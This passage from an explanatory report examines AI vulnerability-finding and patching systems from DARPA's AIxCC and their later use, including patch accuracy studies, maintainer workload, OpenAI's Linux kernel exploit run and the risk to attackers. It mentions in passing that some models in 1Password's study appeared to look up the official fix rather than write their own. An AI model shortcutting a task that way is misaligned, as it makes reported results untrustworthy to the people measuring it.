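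MultiRetrieval repaired 31 flaws and Claude Code repaired 33. Between them they repaired 36 distinct flaws, for about $340 in model fees. Most of these were textbook cases in which the crash report pointed to the mistake and the repair was to add a missing bounds check or null check.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system using only these techniques would have finished in the top three if it had applied them reliably. That is plausible because the finalists lost many points to crashes, but nobody has built such a system. The laboratory agents also had a PoV for every flaw, while a competing system could have used only those its own fuzzer produced.

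Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, also calls the flaws planted in curl rather straightforward in *AIxCC curl details* (2025) on daniel.haxx.se, and says future competitions need to "up their game". Three were null-pointer errors in code for invented network protocols. In another, the code copied a web server's header into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length, much like the caption in the photograph library. Stenberg had not looked closely at the other projects.

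But two of curl's six planted flaws were missed by all seven systems and the laboratory fuzzer. To trigger one of them, the input had to pass through AES encryption and Base64 encoding. The other required a series of bit operations. Language models tended to make a mistake at some point in such a sequence. Stenberg didn't need a triggering input because he was reading the code.

### What the full systems added

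The finalists found 22 flaws that the plain fuzzer missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Fifteen were in delta scans, where a system could read the recent change and write an input aimed at it.

Some of the 22 required input in a complicated file format. One flaw in PDFBox, a Java library for reading PDFs, needed a valid PDF containing an XFA form, which is a block of XML inside the document. Language models could work out this format from the source code.

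Others depended on a logical condition. In one, Commons Compress, a Java library for archives, cleaned up a file path before decoding it. An attacker could URL-encode "../" as "%2e%2e%2f", which passed the clean-up and was then decoded into a path out of the folder. A fuzzer gets no feedback as it comes closer to such a string, but a model that reads the two steps in order can infer what is needed.

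Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to language models. Their best evidence is that Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain each found several of these flaws using little more than basic fuzzing and models. Trail of Bits and Fuzzing Brain had no starting files collected before the competition, so such files can't explain their results. In delta scans, the two systems with directed fuzzing, a conventional technique that steers a fuzzer towards chosen code, found nothing that the others missed.

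This evidence is indirect. Nobody ran a system with its language model removed, or moved one team's technique into another team's system, so the study cannot show how many flaws any single technique accounted for. For example, it does not show whether Atlantis needed eight patching agents or would have scored as well with two. Settling this would require rebuilding seven large systems on one platform and paying for all the model calls again.

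The systems also missed flaws they should have found. By the published counts, the fuzzer found two that no finalist did. A flaw in systemd crashed the program only on the second run with the same input. The organisers ran each PoV 100 times, which would have triggered the crash, but systems that ran theirs only once discarded a correct answer. In shadowsocks, a network proxy, five overflows in the same function differed only by line number, and several systems discarded some as duplicates. This mattered less for patching, because three systems detected the repeated mistake and fixed places where they had no PoV.

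The finalists fixed 16 flaws that neither laboratory agent could fix, but missed nine that at least one agent had fixed. One of the nine was in Wireshark. MultiRetrieval fixed it in the laboratory and was also part of Atlantis, but in the final Atlantis allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and building Wireshark took most of that time.

Most of the undiscovered flaws were in one PDFBox harness, where the planted flaws made the program hang or exhaust its memory. Hangs look nearly identical in a crash report, so systems treated different flaws as one. The hang that was easiest to trigger kept recurring and stopped the fuzzer from reaching the code behind it. A system could have patched that hang temporarily and continued, but none tried. Seven Java flaws, four of them infinite loops, went unpatched by every system and both agents. A hang gives a patching agent little information about where the mistake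 is.

### Patches that passed every test and were still wrong

In the laboratory, a patch had to build, stop the PoV and pass the project's functional tests. Two security experts then checked whether it was semantically correct. Claude Code's patches passed the automatic checks for 53 flaws, but the experts rejected the patches for 20 of those flaws (38%). MultiRetrieval's patches passed for 57 flaws, and the experts rejected the patches for 26 (46%).

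One rejected patch, for the image library libavif, stopped the crash but made the colours wrong along the edges of pictures, an error the tests did not cover. The library calculates a pixel's colour partly from its neighbours, and the patch handled those neighbours incorrectly.

Another patch was for Commons Compress. An archive can contain a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, and a malicious archive can use one to reach outside the folder where the user unpacks it. The right fix checks where the link leads without changing the link. The patch instead rewrote relative links as absolute paths. That blocks the attack, but if the user later moves the folder, the links still point to the old location.

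Some patches did not address the mistake. The agents often stopped infinite loops by adding a fixed limit on repetitions, which may also cut off large, legitimate files.

Patch accuracy varied widely among the competition systems. Of the patches that counted, 16% of Atlantis's and 21% of Buttercup's were wrong. Both systems tested patches against several PoVs and had a model review failures or finished patches. All 11 of Shellphish's patches were correct, though Zhang and colleagues suspect that strict filtering and an easier set of flaws partly explain this. For Theori, 68% of patches were wrong, and for Fuzzing Brain, 77%, probably because both systems submitted many patches in parallel without removing duplicates.

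The competition rates are not strictly comparable with the laboratory ones. A competing system patched mainly flaws it had found itself, which were probably the easier ones, and the rules for duplicate patches and failed functional tests also affect the competition rates. Kim and colleagues' own figures are less favourable to Atlantis. It had patches that passed the available tests for 42 flaws, but the organisers credited 31 after manual inspection, so 26% earned nothing. The organisers did not explain their individual decisions, and some of the 11 uncredited patches may have been duplicates. By either set of figures, a maintainer who merged the winning system's patches without reading them would have accepted roughly one bad patch for every three to five good ones.

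## What became of the systems after August 2025

The systems in the final also found bugs that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, and *AI Pentesting Agents* (Ganglani, 2026) still uses that figure. The later total of 27 comes from Ada Logics, a security company that the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) chose to check the candidate bugs before anyone reported them to maintainers. Ada Logics reproduced all 27, according to Woeste of OSTIF. The totals probably differ because DARPA announced its figure before this check, and because the 27 include bugs that turned out not to matter for security.

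Reproducing a bug shows that a program fails, but its maintainers decide whether the failure is a security problem. Apache POI's maintainers, for example, tell users to expect any type of exception (Java's signal of an error) when the library processes a document, so they don't count a file that merely triggers one as a vulnerability. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the other bugs, but the project had not fixed it. Some bugs had disappeared by the time Ada Logics looked. Woeste thinks this is because competitors had contributed their harnesses to the projects, and fuzzing with those harnesses found the same bugs again.

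The affected projects included curl and healthcare-data-harmonization, one of the three medical projects in which the organisers had planted no bugs. Several of the bug reports that maintainers received came with a patch written by one of the systems. Woeste suggests that future systems should read a project's documentation before reporting a bug, to learn what its maintainers count as a security problem.

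### Released, but hard to run

All seven finalists published their code, as the rules required. More than half a year later, the systems were still "largely unusable outside their original teams", according to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Atlantis, for example, was built for a cloud environment that the organisers had shut down. It needed more than 20 virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud and 42 tebibytes of storage, and it used Azure's own software to add machines as it ran.

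That description fits Atlantis better than it fits some of its rivals. According to the same paper, Trail of Bits, Theori and the FuzzingBrain team had released standalone versions, and Shellphish had published instructions for running Artiphishell locally. Chin and colleagues include several members of Team Atlanta and were presenting their own solution, so they had some reason to stress the problem.

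The seven systems were also hard to combine. Anyone who wanted to use Atlantis's fuzzers with Buttercup's patching agents had to rewrite one inside the other. Each team had also built its own software for tracking model spending and testing patches, so a change by one model provider could require seven separate repairs.

OSS-CRS is a common platform for running such systems on an ordinary computer. To scan the photograph library from the earlier example, a maintainer would write one configuration file that names the systems to use and assigns each its own processor cores, memory and spending limit for language models. OSS-CRS then prepares the systems, compiles the library and starts the search. It blocks any model call that would exceed the limit.

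The systems run in isolation but can exchange seeds, PoVs and patches through the platform. One system might find the oversized caption, for example, and another might then write the missing length check. To test that patch, OSS-CRS restores a saved copy of the compiled library and rebuilds only what the patch affects. This should save time on large projects like Wireshark, which are slow to build.

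Chin and colleagues moved Atlantis to the platform and ran it on eight projects that Google's OSS-Fuzz service already fuzzes. It found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them of high severity, which conventional fuzzing had had a chance to find first. The test shows that Atlantis can do useful work without the competition's cloud. The share of the projects' flaws that it found is unknown, because nobody knows how many they contain.

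OpenSSF now hosts both OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain, and three teams have continued to find bugs. Woeste reports that Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, of which maintainers had fixed nine and confirmed eight more. FuzzingBrain found 62 in 26 projects, with 43 confirmed and 36 patched. Maintainers had accepted just under 70% of the reports in both cases. The rest may be wrong or not yet reviewed. 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and related components and ten in other software.

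### The integration prize and the slow uptake by operators

In August 2025 the agencies added $1.4 million to pay finalists to use their systems on important real software. DARPA reviewed each team's proposals and monitored its contact with the maintainers. By the time the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data store Redis, and DARPA had awarded $830,000.

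According to Cybersecurity Dive, a team could earn up to $200,000 in total and $10,000 per project. The total payout was $830,000, exactly $10,000 for each of the 83 vulnerabilities. Paying $10,000 for each of the 30-odd projects would have cost less than half that. Either DARPA paid several teams for work on the same project, or the rate was $10,000 per vulnerability. About 40% of the money remained unspent.

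DARPA has had less success with the companies that run power, water and health systems. It briefed the councils through which each sector works with the government, and introduced teams to operators. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" critical infrastructure organisations. Some operators did not see how the system would work in their environment, and some thought their own security staff were enough. Others were interested but could not get permission. Nighswander called this the biggest limitation so far.

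Carney says his conversations with operators are often about checking patches. Many run customised equipment and struggle to test a fix before installing it. The finalists' systems test their patches, but mainly by running the software project's own tests. A patched library that passes its tests may still cause problems in a hospital device that depends on a quirk of the old version, so an operator would have to test the device as well.

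The most successful partnership so far is between Trail of Bits and the Department of Health and Human Services, which are working to find flaws in medical devices. Michael Brown, the company's principal security engineer, says the project has fixed many vulnerabilities with the help of health-care providers and their suppliers, though he gives no number.

Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system for this work. Analysts usually get firmware, the software built into a device, as a compiled binary. Buttercup and its rivals compiled source code with a sanitizer and then edited that source, and they can't do either with only a binary. Language models also handle binary code less well than source code because it looks much less like human language. Even with a good tool, finding a flaw in old equipment may not help much if the operator can't install a fix.

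Infrastructure companies may still benefit without signing anything, because their vendors' products include open-source packages. For example, if Team Atlanta's reports lead to a safer U-Boot, the program that starts many embedded devices, new devices can ship with the safer version.

DARPA has also selected Xint, Theori's commercial successor to RoboDuck, to examine messaging apps used across the US military, according to a company press release of 29 September, *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (Business Wire, 2026). For its application to DARPA, Xint scanned the Android version of Signal for an hour and found three uncaught exceptions that crashed the app. Signal's maintainers fixed them, though POI's maintainers would probably have rejected similar reports. In September 2026, Xint also launched a service for analysing binaries.

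### Too many reports

By 2026 many maintainers already had more bug reports than they could handle. curl closed its bug bounty after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. Valid reports also create work for maintainers. According to Chin and colleagues, the maintainers of FFmpeg, a video library, criticised Google for sending valid bugs without patches and called the reports "CVE slop", after the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities (CVE).

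The workload of Linux kernel developers has grown from around 500 catalogued vulnerabilities fixed per release to close to 2,000, according to figures that the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman presented and TechSpot (2026) reported.

The finalists respond that their systems can supply a PoV and a patch with a report, so the maintainer doesn't have to chase invented bugs or start the repair from scratch. But people still have to check whether the crash matters to the project and whether the patch is correct.

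*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) gives an idea of how much checking that can involve. In a pilot called Codename MDASH, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings for six open-source projects to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, about 95% of the findings never reached a maintainer as separate reports. Some were presumably duplicates or harmless bugs rather than false alarms, but without the checking, the maintainers would have had to sort through them all.

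Trail of Bits does similar work for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme in which Trail of Bits engineers reproduce each finding, compare it with the project's documentation, remove duplicates, reassess its severity and write patches in the form the maintainers prefer. OpenAI concedes that its models produce many false positives that could add to maintainers' backlogs. OSTIF arranged the same kind of human triage for the 27 bugs from the final, but the competition's scoring did not account for this work.

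### Newer models, same flaws

Better models reduce the checking only if more of their patches are right. In early 2026, Team Atlanta tested this on the 63 planted flaws from the final, using ten combinations of four coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, and five models (*Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, 2026). Each combination received the source code, a PoV and the crash report, and had three attempts to produce a patch that passed the automatic checks. The team then reviewed the resulting 630 patches by hand.

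The best set-ups correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws (71%), up from 33 (52%) for Claude Code with an older model in the 2025 laboratory test. Even the weakest repaired about 36. The improvement may be larger than this suggests, because a flaw counted as repaired in 2025 if any of three runs succeeded, while each 2026 set-up had only one run. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent. Microsoft's Copilot, running another company's model, often did as well as that company's own agent.

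Wrong patches remained common. Of the patches that passed the automatic checks, about 20% were wrong for the best set-up and 40% for the worst, compared with 38% for Claude Code in 2025. Most often, the faulty patches changed the program's normal behaviour. In several cases, a patch correctly checked for a null pointer but then returned early, skipping work the function still had to do. Other patches stopped the crash but left its cause in place, for example by enlarging a buffer when the program had miscalculated a length. In a Wireshark challenge, many agents' patches relied on a length value from the incoming packet, which an attacker controls.

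The team also gave a model several patches for the same flaw and asked it to choose the best. The model had no information about which patches were correct, but overall its choices did at least as well as the best single set-up. Three candidates were usually enough. Comparing patches probably helps because an overcomplicated one stands out beside a simple one. The method works only if at least one candidate is correct.

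1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports much less favourable results. Researchers at the password-manager company chose six recent, serious vulnerabilities in software such as Chrome and the Linux kernel, whose fixes each touched several files, functions or code paths. They had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 generate 6,480 patches and excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to look for the official fix. Of the rest, 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly and 20.1% fixed it but changed unrelated behaviour. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw in place, introduced a new one or did both.

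The researchers varied the quality of the guidance they gave the models. The share of clean patches was 31% with carefully checked guidance and 15% with wrong guidance. Bad prompts therefore explain only a small part of the gap between this result and Team Atlanta's.

The difficulty of the flaws probably explains more of it. Many of the competition's planted flaws could be fixed by adding one missing check, whereas 1Password chose flaws because they were complicated to repair. In Spring AI, a Java framework, user input reached a component that could run code. The models often blocked certain characters in the input, which an attacker could get around by writing the input differently. The proper repair was to replace the component with a restricted one.

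The 26% figure is also lower because it averages every attempt, including some in which the model had to produce a patch in one go, while Team Atlanta's agents could see an error and try again. The grading is less certain too. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* used the two models to grade the patches and sent their disagreements to human reviewers, so a mistake that both models made could go unnoticed. 1Password later acknowledged feedback that its constraints may have held the models back. Its 26% is best read as a warning about hard repairs with little supervision, and Team Atlanta's 71% as the rate for a more ordinary mix of flaws.

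An attempt cost $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude, including automatic validation. At a 26% success rate, that is roughly $8 to $11 per clean patch. These figures exclude the cost of having an experienced engineer identify the clean patches, which would soon exceed them.

### OpenAI's Linux run

The largest of these efforts targeted the Linux kernel, on which nearly every system had failed in the 2024 semifinal. On 4 November 2026 OpenAI described a single run in which an unreleased model found and exploited 948 kernel vulnerabilities and generated patches for them. Each vulnerability allows local privilege escalation, meaning someone with an ordinary account on a computer can take full control of it. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost of the model calls at $1.2 million.

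The pipeline broadly resembles the competition systems. Scout agents chose parts of the kernel to examine, and analyst agents searched them for suspicious logic. Other agents then tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in a virtual machine. They reproduced 1,724, according to *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026). A final group wrote exploits that had to work against the kernel's modern defences and drafted patches for people to review.

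Leong writes that OpenAI "found and fixed" the flaws, but drafting a patch does not by itself fix a flaw. If these patches were wrong as often as those from Team Atlanta's best set-up, about 190 of the 948 would need to be redone. OpenAI says the kernel's maintainers are moving quickly, but this one run found almost twice as many vulnerabilities as a whole kernel release used to fix.

Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, gives the cost as about $1,280 per vulnerability. This figure is not comparable with the final's $6,600 per distinct flaw found or with DARPA's $152 per task. The $6,600 covers cloud computing and seven overlapping searches, and the $152 is an average over tasks, not flaws. OpenAI's $1,280 covers only model calls, at prices OpenAI sets, and is an average per working exploit, which is harder to produce than a PoV. Dividing by all 1,724 reproduced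 flaws would give about $700.

The success rates aren't comparable either. OpenAI's run has no equivalent of the final's 86% discovery rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the kernel contains. Team Atlanta and 1Password told their agents about each flaw in advance, so they measured only repair.

Similar caution applies to Cybersecurity Dive's claim that the finalists' open-source tools are far cheaper than the AI companies' products. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told the publication that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on Claude without realising it. But the finalists' systems also call commercial models, and Atlantis cost about $2,000 per challenge in the final. Their lower cost may come more from spending limits and cheap conventional fuzzing than from being open-source.

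### Help for attackers

A tool that proves flaws in other people's software is also useful to attackers. Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that such tools give a potential advantage to attackers who have access to the same data. Attackers also have the source code of the finalists' systems.

Taking control of a program is harder than crashing it, but newer models have become better at it. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with its next model, Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits.

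Defenders reply that attackers will have such tools anyway, so withholding the open ones would mainly hurt maintainers who can't afford anything else. TechSpot reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects, which is some evidence for this. Defenders also have an advantage in new code, because they can scan a change and fix any flaws they find before releasing it. Attackers also have little use for the half of a system that writes patches.

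This reply is weaker for software already in use. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, and hospitals take more than a year on average to install one. Faster discovery could leave them exposed to more known flaws at once, even if every maintainer responded within a day. The 2025 systems probably add little to that danger now that general-purpose models can do much of the same work. An OpenAI model that can write 948 kernel exploits in one run adds far more, though the company had not released it when it published the results.
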